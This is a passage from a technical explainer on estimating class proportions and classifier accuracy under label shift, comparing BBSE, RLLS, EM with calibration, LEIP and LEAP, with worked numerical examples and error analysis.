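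Their third suggestion is to merge the classes that cause trouble and estimate the proportions of the others. This works if the classifier assigns each label at the same rate to all the classes being merged. If the rates differ and one of these classes grows faster than another, the mix of inputs in the combined class changes and label shift no longer holds for it. For instance, a developer might merge melanoma with a rarer skin cancer that the classifier usually mistakes for a mole. If only the rarer cancer became more common, the classifier would label a smaller share of the combined class as melanoma, and the estimates for the other classes could be wrong too.

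A rare source class also limits σ, which can't exceed the smallest source proportion. If a class makes up 1% of the source data, σ is at most 0.01, however good the classifier is. This is partly a matter of scale, because calculating a class weight involves dividing by the source proportion, which magnifies small errors when the class is rare. But the recall of a rare class is also estimated from few labelled cases. Lipton and colleagues recommend building a source dataset with equal class proportions when developers can choose which classes to label and don't know what the target data will look like.

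### Regularised weights

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, point out that BBSE's estimate can be arbitrarily bad in small samples, because the estimated matrix can be arbitrarily close to singular. Their alternative, regularised learning under label shift (RLLS), estimates how far the weights are from 1, which is their value when nothing has shifted. Write θ = w − 1, and let b be the change in the predicted-label distribution from source to target. RLLS picks the θ that minimises

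‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where Δ reflects the uncertainty in C. The first term rewards weights that explain the change in predicted labels, and the second penalises large departures from no shift. RLLS then sets w = 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1.

On target 1, θ is −0.6 for A and 0.6 for B. The estimated share of B is 80% with λ = 1 and 65% with λ = 0.5. A smaller λ deliberately biases the estimate to reduce its noise. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give a rule for choosing between λ = 1 and λ = 0, based on σ, the sample sizes and the largest shift the user wants to guard against. With 1,000 source cases and a shift as large as target 1's, and leaving out logarithmic factors as they do, the rule requires about 18 target cases before using λ = 1 for the example's classifier and about 4,100 for the weakest classifier in the table.

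They also prove an error bound for θ that needs no minimum number of source cases and is smaller than BBSE's by a factor of k. The bound still divides by σ, so it becomes large when the classifier barely separates two classes.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, RLLS outperformed BBSE in every setting, though by varying amounts. In one test with 1,000 source images, they retrained a classifier using the estimated weights. Ignoring the weights worked best with very few target images, an intermediate λ worked best with 10 to 500, and λ = 1 worked best with more than 1,000. They warn that a classifier trained without weights sometimes beat both methods.

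The penalty may not explain all of the improvement over BBSE. By the triangle inequality, the minimisation returns BBSE's solution whenever Δ is no larger than the smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that a penalty of one hundredth of the theoretical Δ worked better, and a penalty that small would often have no effect. Other details, such as how each program handled negative weights, could account for some of the difference. RLLS has become a common choice, and *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark of methods for adapting classifiers to new data, uses it by default to estimate target proportions.

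### Sharing information between similar classes

RLLS pulls all the weights towards 1 and ignores how the classes are related. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, connects similar classes, such as car and bus, in a graph. For most datasets, he builds the graph from the class names, using a model that turns text into vectors. Before seeing the data, the method assumes that connected classes have similar target proportions and that, in the confusion matrix, connected labels receive similar shares of each true class. It then updates these assumptions with the counts, so the estimates for a class with few examples also use information from its neighbours.

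Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each proportion, whereas BBSE and RLLS give single numbers. The ranges account for uncertainty in both the confusion matrix and the target counts. Kimura also proves that the bias from a wrong graph shrinks as the data grow.

He tested the method with 5,000 labelled images for the confusion matrix and 10,000 target images. The table gives the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated proportions.

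| Estimator | MNIST (10 classes) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE | 0.038 | 0.112 | 1.62 |
| RLLS | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.92 |
| Graph-smoothed | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.22 |

BBSE should do badly on CIFAR-100, because here it has to estimate a matrix of 10,000 entries from only 50 labelled images per class. But Kimura reports an error of 2.10 for expectation-maximisation on that dataset, and the sum of absolute differences between two sets of proportions can't be more than 2, so the results need checking. The comparison with the older methods may be unreliable, at least with 100 classes.

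The assumption about similar classes also won't suit every application. Cars and buses may well both become more common when a camera moves to a busier road. But in a flu epidemic, influenza can rise sharply while other infections with similar symptoms do not. When data are scarce, the graph would then pull their estimated proportions towards each other.

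## How does expectation-maximisation recover the new proportions, and why does calibration matter?

Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the new class proportions from the classifier's full softmax outputs, whereas BBSE with a hard confusion matrix uses only its predicted labels. EM is a general method for fitting a statistical model when some data is missing, in this case the true class of each target case. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) cites work by Peters and Coberly from 1976 as an early use of EM for this purpose. The version in common use comes from *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002). One of its motivating examples is a classifier trained on a medical study with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, then applied to a population where nobody knows how common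 the disease is.

### The algorithm

If the user knew the new proportions, Bayes' rule would correct each softmax output for them. If the user had the corrected outputs, their average would give the new proportions. EM starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations:

1. Take the source proportions as the first guess.
2. Divide the current guess by the source proportions to get class weights. Multiply each target case's outputs by these weights, and rescale them so that they add up to one.
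3. Average the rescaled outputs over all target cases. The result is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Write f_y(x) for the softmax output for class y on input x. One round computes

new q(y) = average over target cases of w(y) f_y(x) / Σ w(k) f_k(x),

where w(y) is the current guess for class y divided by p(y), and the sum runs over all classes k.

On target 1, the classifier labels 43% of cases A and gives them an output of 0.24 for B. It labels the other 57% B and gives them an output of 0.933 for B. In the first round both weights are 1, so the new guess for the proportion of B is the average output, 0.43 × 0.24 + 0.57 × 0.933 = 0.635. The weights for the second round are 0.365/0.5 = 0.73 for A and 0.635/0.5 = 1.27 for B.

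| Round | Current guess for B | Rescaled output for B, cases labelled A | Rescaled output for B, cases labelled B | New guess for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.933 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.635 | 0.355 | 0.961 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.424 | 0.970 | 0.736 |
| 4 | 0.736 | 0.468 | 0.975 | 0.757 |
| 10 | 0.793 | 0.547 | 0.982 | 0.795 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.558 | 0.982 | 0.800 |

On target 1, the guess converges to the true share, 0.800, and the rescaled outputs converge to the true frequencies of B among the cases that receive each label. On target 2, the guess falls to 0.365 in the first round and then converges to 0.200.

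Near the end, each round removes only about 28% of the remaining error. The estimate converges faster when the classifier separates the classes better, and Saerens and his co-authors needed at most five rounds on a simulated dataset. Each round takes little computation because it reuses the classifier's stored outputs instead of retraining it. The first guess must give every class a positive share, because step 2 multiplies by the current guess and a class that starts at zero stays at zero.

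### The likelihood and its maximum

Each round of EM raises the likelihood of the target inputs, or leaves it unchanged. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the likelihood is

L(w) = Σ log( Σ w(y) f_y(x) ),

where the outer sum runs over target cases and the inner sum over classes. The weights can't be negative, and Σ p(y) w(y) must equal 1 so that the new proportions add up to one. If the outputs are correct probabilities, the inner sum is q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more common the input x should be in the target than in the source.

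For target 1, L divided by the number of cases is 0 when the share of B is 0.5, 0.069 at 0.7, 0.078 at 0.8 and 0.069 at 0.9. It peaks at 0.8 because a target with 80% B should have 57% of its cases labelled B, which is the share the user observes.

Saerens and his co-authors warned that EM might stop at a local maximum, a peak that is not the highest. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that L has no such peaks. For each target case, the inner sum is linear in the weights. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, so L, as a sum of these logarithms, is concave too. The allowed weights form a convex set, so a straight line between any two of them stays within the set. If one peak were lower than another, L would have to curve upwards somewhere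 on the line between them, which a concave function cannot do.

A concave function can still have a flat top, where many sets of weights are equally good. This happens if the weights can change without changing the inner sum for any target case. For a change in direction v, the second derivative of L is

−Σ (Σ v(y) f_y(x))² / (Σ w(y) f_y(x))².

It is zero only if Σ v(y) f_y(x) = 0 for every target case. In the example, the classifier has two output vectors, (0.76, 0.24) and (0.067, 0.933), and only v = 0 satisfies this condition for both, so the maximum is unique.

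An extreme case is a pneumonia model that gives every patient a 0.1% chance of pneumonia. EM would stop after one round and return the source rate of 0.1%, whatever the true rate. BBSE's procedure would catch the problem by checking for a singular matrix, but EM gives no warning. Ziegler and Czyż avoid this problem with a Bayesian estimator based on predicted labels. It gives a range of plausible proportions, which stays wide when the labels contain no information about a class.

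Saerens and his co-authors also use the likelihood to test whether the proportions have changed. They double the gain in L over the source proportions and compare the result with a chi-square distribution, which describes how large it tends to be when nothing has changed. With two classes, the threshold at the 1% level is 6.6. A sample of 1,000 cases from target 1 gives about 156, and even 43 cases would typically reach the threshold. But the test assumes label shift. On 1,000 cases from target 3, it gives about 45, well above the threshold, even though the class proportions haven't changed.

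### Why EM needs calibrated outputs

BBSE uses labelled source cases to measure how often the classifier makes each kind of error. EM treats the softmax outputs as the true probabilities of each class on the source, so errors in them carry over to its estimate of the new proportions.

Doubling the raw scores of the example's classifier leaves every predicted label the same but raises confidence from 0.76 to 0.909 for label A and from 0.933 to 0.995 for label B. BBSE still estimates B's share of target 1 at 80%, with either a hard or a soft matrix, but EM estimates it at 63%. On unlabelled source data, EM estimates B's share at 41% instead of the correct 50%. More data would not reduce either error.

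Alexandari and colleagues propose a partial remedy. They set the source proportions p(y) that EM needs to the classifier's average output on held-out source cases, rather than to the label frequencies. They prove that only this choice makes EM estimate no shift when there is none. Without a shift, EM's first round returns the average output, so EM stays at its starting guess only if that guess equals the average. With the doubled scores, the average output for B on the source is 0.43. Using it changes the estimated weights on target 1 from 0.74 and 1.26 to 0.60 and 1.52, which is closer to the true 0.4 and 1.6 but still wrong.

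Overconfidence can also make EM underestimate a shift. Suppose that two classes are equally common in the source, and the classifier labels a share r of each class correctly but always reports confidence c. EM then recovers only a fraction

(2r − 1) / (2c − 1)

of the change in proportions. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the fraction is 0.75, so EM would estimate a true share of 80% as 72.5%. Garg and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, use a classifier of this kind to show that the error grows with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift.

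Saerens and colleagues got similar results with a small neural network trained on simulated data with two equally common classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7%, and when it was 90%, EM estimated 85.6%. Both estimates are too close to 50%, as they would be for an overconfident network.

Saerens and his co-authors concluded that EM was better than the confusion-matrix method, which gave 18.1% and 80.9%. But they describe estimating the matrix on the training set, where a network makes fewer errors than it does on new data. A classifier that labels 90% of each class correctly, as theirs roughly did, would assign 18% of cases to a class whose true share is 10%. The matrix therefore seems to have corrected almost nothing, so the comparison is weak evidence about how BBSE performs with held-out data.

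Garg and his co-authors prove that canonical calibration can be enough for EM. Under canonical calibration, among all the source cases that receive a particular output vector, the classes occur in the proportions given by that vector. The example's classifier meets this condition. It is weaker than complete calibration, where each output is the true probability given the exact input. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* states that EM needs complete calibration, but the proof shows that it does not.

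A classifier can be calibrated for each class separately and still give wrong estimates of the new proportions. Garg and his co-authors construct a three-class classifier that is calibrated for each class, but whose full output vectors are not. When the true target proportions are 80%, 10% and 10%, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%, even with unlimited data.

### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

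Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), which Alexandari and colleagues introduced, keeps the single temperature T of ordinary temperature scaling and adds a constant b_y to the score for each class. With raw scores z_y, the calibrated output for class y is

e^(z_y/T + b_y) / Σ e^(z_k/T + b_k).

Developers choose T and the constants to maximise the likelihood of the true labels on held-out source data. With two classes, this method is the same as Platt scaling, an older calibration method.

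A temperature of 2 would correct the doubled scores, but it can't correct a classifier that systematically favours one class. Suppose instead that the example's score for B is always 0.5 too low. The confidence for label A is then 0.839 when it should be 0.76, and the confidence for label B is 0.895 when it should be 0.933. A single temperature can't lower the first and raise the second, but adding 0.5 to the score for B corrects both.

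At the best-fitting constants b_y, the average output for each class equals that class's share of the held-out data. Counting labels and averaging outputs therefore give the same source proportions.

Alexandari and colleagues tested the estimators on image datasets, which they resampled to create pure label shift. The table gives the median squared error in the class weights, in thousandths, on CIFAR-10 for the most extreme shifts they tried. They used 8,000 labelled source images and 8,000 target images.

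| Calibration | EM | BBSE, soft matrix | RLLS, soft matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| BCTS | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

EM had by far the largest error without calibration and by far the smallest with BCTS. Ordinary temperature scaling helped it very little here, but vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier as well as a constant, did about as well as BCTS. When the samples grew from 4,000 to 8,000 images, the error of uncalibrated EM rose from 7.63 to 7.95, while that of uncalibrated BBSE fell from 1.33 to 0.92.

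The results were similar for photographs of the retina graded for diabetic eye disease. When the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%, BCTS calibration with 1,500 labelled images cut EM's error in the weights from 0.057 to 0.010. With the same calibration, the error was 0.014 for BBSE and 0.022 for RLLS.

EM did not always have the lowest error. On CIFAR-100, with mild shifts and 10,000 images in each sample, RLLS had an error of 0.073 and EM had 0.088 when both used BCTS. Mild shifts should favour RLLS because it pulls the weights towards 1. BCTS also has to fit 100 constants on this dataset, from about 100 images per class.

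BCTS calibrates the classifier only on the source. LaSCal, the method of Popordanoska and colleagues, estimates calibration error on the target without target labels. For each class and each range of outputs, it estimates how often the class occurs on the target and compares that frequency with the classifier's output. To estimate the frequency, it takes the share of source cases that truly belong to the class and fall in the range, multiplies it by the class weight, and divides by the share of target cases in the range. In the example, 15% of source cases are truly B but labelled A, so the estimated frequency of B among cases labelled A on target 1 is 0.15 × 1.6 / 0.43 = 0.558, while the classifier's output for B is 0.24.

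### How BBSE and EM are related

Garg and his co-authors show that BBSE and EM are two versions of one procedure. Both summarise each input by some quantity z that depends on the input alone. Under label shift, the distribution of z within each class doesn't change, so

q(z) = Σ p(z, y) w(y).

The user can observe q(z) on the target and estimate p(z, y) from labelled source data, then look for weights that make the two sides match. In BBSE with hard labels, z is the predicted label, which gives one equation per label to solve directly. In EM, z is the whole softmax vector, which can take too many values to solve this way, so EM maximises the likelihood instead. This minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sides, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Calibration lets EM skip estimating p(z, y), because the classifier's output already gives the probability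 of each class for a given z.

A confusion matrix can be used to calibrate a classifier. For each predicted label, it gives the share of source cases with that label that belong to each class, and these shares can replace the softmax output. The result is calibrated however bad the original outputs were. The example's classifier already outputs these shares, so EM and BBSE agree on all three targets.

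The drawback is that every case with the same label gets the same output. Suppose a finer version of the example's classifier splits the 625 source cases labelled A into two groups. Its confidence is 0.92 on 375 of them, of which 345 are truly A, and 0.52 on the other 250, of which 130 are truly A. The average confidence is still 0.76, but the two groups now provide different evidence. With 1,000 cases from target 1 and exactly known source rates, the standard error of the estimated share of B is 0.024 using labels alone and about 0.019 using the finer outputs. Matching that precision with labels alone would take about two-thirds more target cases.

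Garg and his co-authors found the same effect in simulated data. When they grouped the true probabilities into bins and gave each case its bin's average, the error fell as they used more bins. On simulated data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, maximum likelihood with BCTS had a mean squared error up to ten times lower than that of the confusion-matrix methods, with the greatest advantage under severe shifts. This advantage disappeared with hard labels, so it came from the finer outputs and not from the likelihood.

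They also prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true weights as the target sample grows, under these conditions:

- Label shift holds, and every class in the target also occurs in the source.
- The classifier is canonically calibrated on the source.
- The soft confusion matrix is invertible. For a calibrated classifier, this is the same as saying that no class's distribution of outputs is a weighted sum of the others'.

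BBSE needs the first condition and an invertible matrix, but not calibration. For finite samples, Garg and his co-authors bound the error of maximum likelihood, roughly, by

(1/σ) × (a/√m + bE).

Here m is the number of target cases, E is the calibration error on the source, and a and b are constants. In this bound, σ measures how well the outputs separate the classes, much as the smallest singular value does for BBSE. More target data shrinks the first term but not the second. To reduce E, developers need more labelled source data or a more flexible calibration method, but a method that is too flexible can overfit when labelled data are scarce.

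EM is therefore usually the better choice if the user has enough labelled data to fit BCTS, especially when the shift may be large. BBSE is safer if the outputs are poorly calibrated and the user can't correct them.

### Updating the proportions one case at a time

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* proposes a method called LEIP, which updates the estimated proportions after each case instead of after each pass through the data. It works as follows:

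1. Find the lowest class recall on labelled source data. In the example this is 0.70.
2. Rank the target cases by confidence, take that share of them from the top, and count their labels.
3. Go through the remaining cases in order of falling confidence. Reweight each case's outputs using the proportions in the current count, as in step 2 of EM. Add the label with the largest reweighted output to the count.
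4. Use the final count to reweight every target case once more, and report the shares of the resulting labels.

The argument for LEIP is that it should tolerate worse calibration than EM because it needs only the correct top label after each reweighting, not exact probabilities. LEIP also assumes that the classifier is accurate and that its most confident predictions are nearly all correct. The paper justifies the cut-off in step 1 by noting that, under label shift, overall accuracy can't fall below the lowest recall. This is true, but it doesn't mean that the most confident 70% of cases are all labelled correctly. In target 1, only about 88% of them would be.

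Step 4 counts labels, so LEIP can be wrong even with perfect probabilities and unlimited data. On target 1, where the true share of B is 80%, all cases labelled A have the same confidence, so the result depends on how the method handles ties. If it treats all of them as confident, it returns 57%, the raw share of cases labelled B. If it takes exactly 70% of cases, the count favours B so strongly that the method relabels every case B and returns 100%. With the finer outputs described above, LEIP returns 81.4% when it counts cases at the cut-off as confident, which is close only because most of its remaining errors cancel.

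It did well in the paper's tests on trained networks. The table gives the mean squared error in the class weights, in thousandths, for extreme shifts and the largest labelled samples tested (4,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for MNIST).

| Dataset and calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 2.60 | 10.4 | 9.41 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 2.70 | 6.04 | 5.39 |
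| CIFAR-10, BCTS | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.39 |
| MNIST, none | 2.29 | 3.20 | 3.29 |
| MNIST, temperature scaling | 2.52 | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| MNIST, BCTS | 2.58 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

With BCTS, LEIP had a lower error than EM in every setting. The improvement was larger for mild shifts on CIFAR-10, where the error fell from 0.81 to 0.41. But with temperature scaling on MNIST, EM had the lower error in all nine combinations of shift and sample size. These are among the main results of *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, and they contradict its claim that LEIP consistently beats EM under different calibrations.

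When the outputs were poorly calibrated, the way the source proportions were estimated mattered more than whether EM or LEIP was used. The main results use average outputs to compute the weights, as Alexandari and colleagues did. When the researchers counted source labels instead, EM's error on MNIST without calibration fell from 3.20 to 0.30, well below that of RLLS. Alexandari and colleagues had found that counting labels gave poor results unless the calibration included class constants. A developer who can't use BCTS could test both ways of estimating the source proportions by resampling labelled source data to a known new mix and checking which one recovers it.

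## How do the new proportions become an accuracy estimate, and how precise is it?

BBSE and EM estimate the target's class proportions, but the user wants the classifier's accuracy. The simplest way to estimate it is to average the source recalls, weighted by the new proportions. Another way is to correct the classifier's confidence for the new proportions and then average it. A third method, LEAP, estimates the whole confusion matrix on the target. If the proportions are exact and the classifier is calibrated, all three methods give the correct accuracy on target 1, 0.750.

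### Recall reweighting

Recall reweighting puts the estimated proportions q(y) and the source recalls r(y) into the earlier formula for accuracy under label shift:

estimated accuracy = Σ q(y) r(y).

On target 1 this gives 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.750, and on target 2 it gives 0.900. Weighting the labelled source cases gives the same result. For target 1, each A case counts as 0.4 of a case and each B case as 1.6, so the weighted share of correct labels is (475 × 0.4 + 350 × 1.6) / 1,000 = 0.750.

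Recall reweighting does not use the classifier's confidence, so calibration matters only if the proportions came from EM. Errors in the proportions have a limited effect on the accuracy estimate. In the example, the two recalls differ by 25 points, so a four-point error in the share of B changes the estimate by one point. If the recalls were equal, the proportions would not affect it. For example, the weakest classifier in the earlier comparison of BBSE's standard errors gives very imprecise proportions, but it labels 55% of each class correctly, so its accuracy is 0.55 for every mix.

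### Corrected confidence

Corrected confidence uses the target inputs themselves:

1. Correct each target case's softmax outputs with the class weights, as in EM.
2. Take the corrected probability of the label that the deployed classifier gave.
3. Average these probabilities over the target.

On target 1 the corrected probabilities are as follows.

| | Share of target 1 | Probability of A | Probability of B |
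|---|---|---|---|
| Cases labelled A | 0.43 | 0.442 | 0.558 |
| Cases labelled B | 0.57 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

The estimate is 0.43 × 0.442 + 0.57 × 0.982 = 0.750.

An easy mistake in step 2 is to correct the outputs and then take the largest one again, because confidence normally means the largest output. On target 1 that gives 0.43 × 0.558 + 0.57 × 0.982 = 0.800. This is the accuracy of an adapted classifier that relabels the cases labelled A as B, not the accuracy of the classifier in use. Tasche deliberately measured the accuracy of adapted classifiers in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), where he moved the decision threshold to suit each estimate of the new proportions.

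The mistake can only raise the estimate, because the largest probability is never smaller than the probability of the original label. On target 2 the corrected probabilities are still highest for the original labels, so both calculations give 0.900. A programmer who tested the code only on target 2 would not find the error.

### When the two estimates differ

Write z for the classifier's output vector, f_y(z) for its entry for class y, and ŷ for the predicted label. Under label shift, if the classifier is canonically calibrated on the source, the share of target cases with output z is

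q(z) = p(z) Σ w(k) f_k(z).

Corrected confidence divides by the same sum when it rescales the outputs. The two sums cancel, which leaves

Σ p(z) w(ŷ) f_ŷ(z) = Σ w(y) p(ŷ = y, y),

where the first sum runs over outputs and the second over classes. The right-hand side is recall reweighting. With finite samples the two estimates can still differ a little, because one averages over target cases and the other over source cases.

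Miscalibration can separate them widely. Doubling the raw scores of the example's classifier, as in the discussion of EM, leaves its labels unchanged but makes it overconfident. The estimates for target 1 are then:

| Share of B used | Recall reweighting | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, the true share | 0.750 | 0.877 |
| 63%, EM's estimate from the doubled scores | 0.792 | 0.936 |

Even with the true proportions, corrected confidence is almost 13 points too high. With EM's proportions, miscalibration affects it through both the class weights and the outputs. Recall reweighting is therefore safer when calibration is in doubt.

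Outputs can also be good enough to estimate proportions but not accuracy. If every case in target 1 had a corrected probability of 0.80 for B, the average would match the true share of B, but the accuracy estimate would be 0.43 × 0.20 + 0.57 × 0.80 = 0.542. To estimate accuracy, the outputs must be right on average among the cases that receive each label. Moreo suspects that one calibration method failed in this way in his covariate-shift experiments.

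A large gap between the two estimates suggests a calibration problem, but agreement does not show that either is right. On target 3, where the recall of B has fallen, both methods estimate an accuracy of 0.863 when they use BBSE's proportions, while the true accuracy is 0.725.

### LEAP

Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *LEAP*, treat each cell of the target's confusion matrix as an unknown. The name stands for "linear equations for classifier accuracy prediction". Let c_ij be the share of target cases that have label i and true class j. With n classes there are n² unknowns, which must satisfy four groups of equations:

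- All the cells add up to 1. This is one equation.
- The cells with label i add up to the share of target cases that the classifier labels i, which the user can count. This gives n equations.
- Within each true class, each label has the same share as on the source. This gives n² equations, which follow from label shift.
- The cells with true class j add up to the estimated proportion of that class. This gives another n equations.

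There are (n + 1)² equations in all, more than the number of unknowns, and some repeat what others already imply. With two classes, one equation from each group is enough. For target 1 they are

c_AA + c_AB + c_BA + c_BB = 1

c_BA + c_BB = 0.57

0.70 c_AB − 0.30 c_BB = 0

c_AB + c_BB = 0.80.

The solution is c_AA = 0.19, c_AB = 0.24, c_BA = 0.01 and c_BB = 0.56. Adding c_AA and c_BB, the cells for correct predictions, gives an accuracy of 0.750.

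Other measures come from the same table. One is F1, the harmonic mean of a class's recall and its precision, where precision is the share of the class's labels that are correct. If s is the share of target cases labelled B, and q_B and r_B are the proportion and recall of B, the solution gives

accuracy = 1 + q_B (2r_B − 1) − s

F1 for class B = 2 q_B r_B / (s + q_B).

In the example, F1 for B is 0.800 on the source, 0.818 on target 1 and 0.737 on target 2. On both targets, F1 changes in the opposite direction from accuracy, so a user who cares mainly about finding B cases could draw the wrong conclusion from accuracy alone.

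The other two methods can fill in the table too. Recall reweighting multiplies each source cell by its class weight, and corrected confidence averages the corrected outputs among the cases that receive each label. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki et al., 2025) uses the same kind of averaging but assumes that the classifier is already calibrated on the target. In their comparison, Volpi and colleagues first recalibrated the outputs with LaSCal. This relaxes the assumption but does not remove it, because LaSCal has only one temperature.

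### The variants of LEAP

The variants differ in which equations they use and in how they estimate the proportions:

- S-LEAP multiplies each source cell by its class weight. For accuracy, this is recall reweighting.
- LEAP-ACC solves n² equations chosen from all four groups, with proportions from BBSE (adjusted classify and count).
- LEAP-KDEy solves the same equations but takes its proportions from KDEy, a maximum-likelihood method that uses the outputs of a second classifier.
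- O-LEAP uses all (n + 1)² equations. It looks for cells between 0 and 1 that come as close as possible to satisfying them, measured by the sum of squared errors.

If the proportions solve BBSE's equations exactly, every equation can hold at once and the variants agree. The variants can disagree when the proportions come from another method. Suppose that method estimates that 75% of target 1 is B. S-LEAP then estimates the accuracy at 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.763. But in its table the classifier labels 53.75% of cases B, and the user can see that it actually labels 57% of them B.

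The accuracy formula above keeps the 57% and B's recall, which requires lowering A's recall from 0.95 to 0.82, and gives 0.730. Leaving out the equation for B's recall instead of A's gives 0.795. With two classes, S-LEAP's estimate is always halfway between these two estimates. O-LEAP spreads the disagreement over all the equations and gives about 0.76.

Volpi and colleagues saw a similar effect in a chess dataset with 15 classes. LEAP-KDEy made more of its errors in the row and column of the class whose equations it left out, while O-LEAP's errors were spread more evenly. O-LEAP was also the most accurate variant overall in their tests.

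*QuAcc* (2025), by the same researchers, instead treats the cells of the table as classes and estimates their shares with a quantification method. This makes sense under label shift because the distribution of inputs within each cell also stays the same. But the method must tell correct A labels from wrong ones, so it needs information beyond the label itself.

### Sampling error

The calculations so far used exact rates. Suppose instead that a developer measures the recalls on 500 labelled source cases of each class, then runs the classifier on 1,000 inputs from target 1. Recall reweighting with BBSE's proportions now depends on three measured rates: the two recalls and the share of target inputs that the classifier labels B.

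The delta method converts errors in these rates into an error in the accuracy estimate. It multiplies each rate's standard error by the amount the estimate changes per unit change in that rate. It then squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. With D = r_A + r_B − 1, which is 0.65 here, the changes per unit are

recall of B: q_B (2r_A − 1) / D

recall of A: q_A (2r_B − 1) / D

share labelled B: (r_B − r_A) / D.

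| Measured rate | Value | Standard error | Change per unit | Error in accuracy | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of B | 0.70 | 0.0205 | 1.108 | 0.0227 | 93% |
| Share labelled B | 0.57 | 0.0157 | −0.385 | 0.0060 | 7% |
| Recall of A | 0.95 | 0.0097 | 0.123 | 0.0012 | 0.3% |

The total standard error is 0.0235, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.80. Average confidence has a standard error of only about 0.003 from the target sample, but it is off by 0.109.

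Almost all of the error comes from the measured recall of B, the class that became common. An error in this recall enters the calculation twice. If the developer measured 0.72 instead of 0.70, BBSE would estimate the share of B at 77.6% instead of 80%, and recall reweighting would then multiply that smaller share by a recall that is too high. Both errors raise the accuracy estimate, which becomes 0.771.

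On target 2, where B is rare, the same samples give a standard error of only 0.009, and the three rates contribute similar amounts.

### Where to spend labels

The next table shows how the standard error on target 1 changes with the amount of data.

| Labelled source cases of A | Labelled source cases of B | Unlabelled target cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.0235 |
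| 500 | 500 | 100,000 | 0.0227 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.0235 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0172 |
| 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 0.0190 |

Using a hundred times as many target inputs or adding 500 labeled A cases barely reduces the error, but adding 500 labeled B cases cuts it by more than a quarter. Developers should therefore label more cases of the classes they expect to become common, especially those whose recall is far from 0 or 1. When they don't know which classes will become common, it is reasonable to label equal numbers of each, as Lipton and colleagues recommend.

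The developer can't always choose cases to label by class, because a case's class isn't known until it is labelled. An archive of biopsy results would solve this. Picking cases that the classifier labels B would leave out the B cases it misses, making the recall look too high.

Labelling target cases, if possible, may be the better use of the budget. A random sample of about 340 labelled cases from target 1 would also give a standard error of 0.0235, without assuming label shift. With 500 such cases, the standard error would be 0.019 from the new labels alone and about 0.015 after combining them with the label-shift estimate. The new labels would also show whether the recalls had changed.

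### How much a better estimator can help

Part of the error comes from the target sample, and Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, derives how small that part can be for class proportions. With two classes and m target cases, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches

q² (1 − q)² / (m V),

where q is the true share of one class and V is the variance, across target cases, of that class's corrected probability. V is large when the classifier separates the classes well. On target 1 the corrected probability of B is either 0.558 or 0.982, so V is 0.044. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the estimated share is then 0.024.

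Tasche also relates the formula to the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. A lower Brier score on the target means a smaller variance, so a more accurate classifier helps even when only the class proportions are needed. In his example of 100 target cases, 20% of them positive, the standard error is 0.102 when the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one 76% of the time, and 0.057 when it does so 92% of the time. Even with a perfect classifier, the standard error would be 0.040, because the number of positive cases varies from sample to sample.

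His formula assumes unlimited labelled source data, so in the example it covers only the error from counting target labels, which accounts for 7% of the variance of the accuracy estimate.

Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, account for both samples. Their method estimates the target average of any quantity that depends on an input and its class. Accuracy fits this description if the quantity is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Their estimator has the form

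average of b(x) over the target + average of w(y) × (correct − b(x)) over the source.

Here b(x) is a score that depends only on the input. The second term uses the labelled data to correct errors in the first, as in prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine predictions with a few true labels.

The important condition is that the average of b within each class must equal the recall of that class. The score then has no gap within any class, which is exactly the property that average confidence lacks. In the example, b must satisfy

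0.95 b_A + 0.05 b_B = 0.95

0.30 b_A + 0.70 b_B = 0.70,

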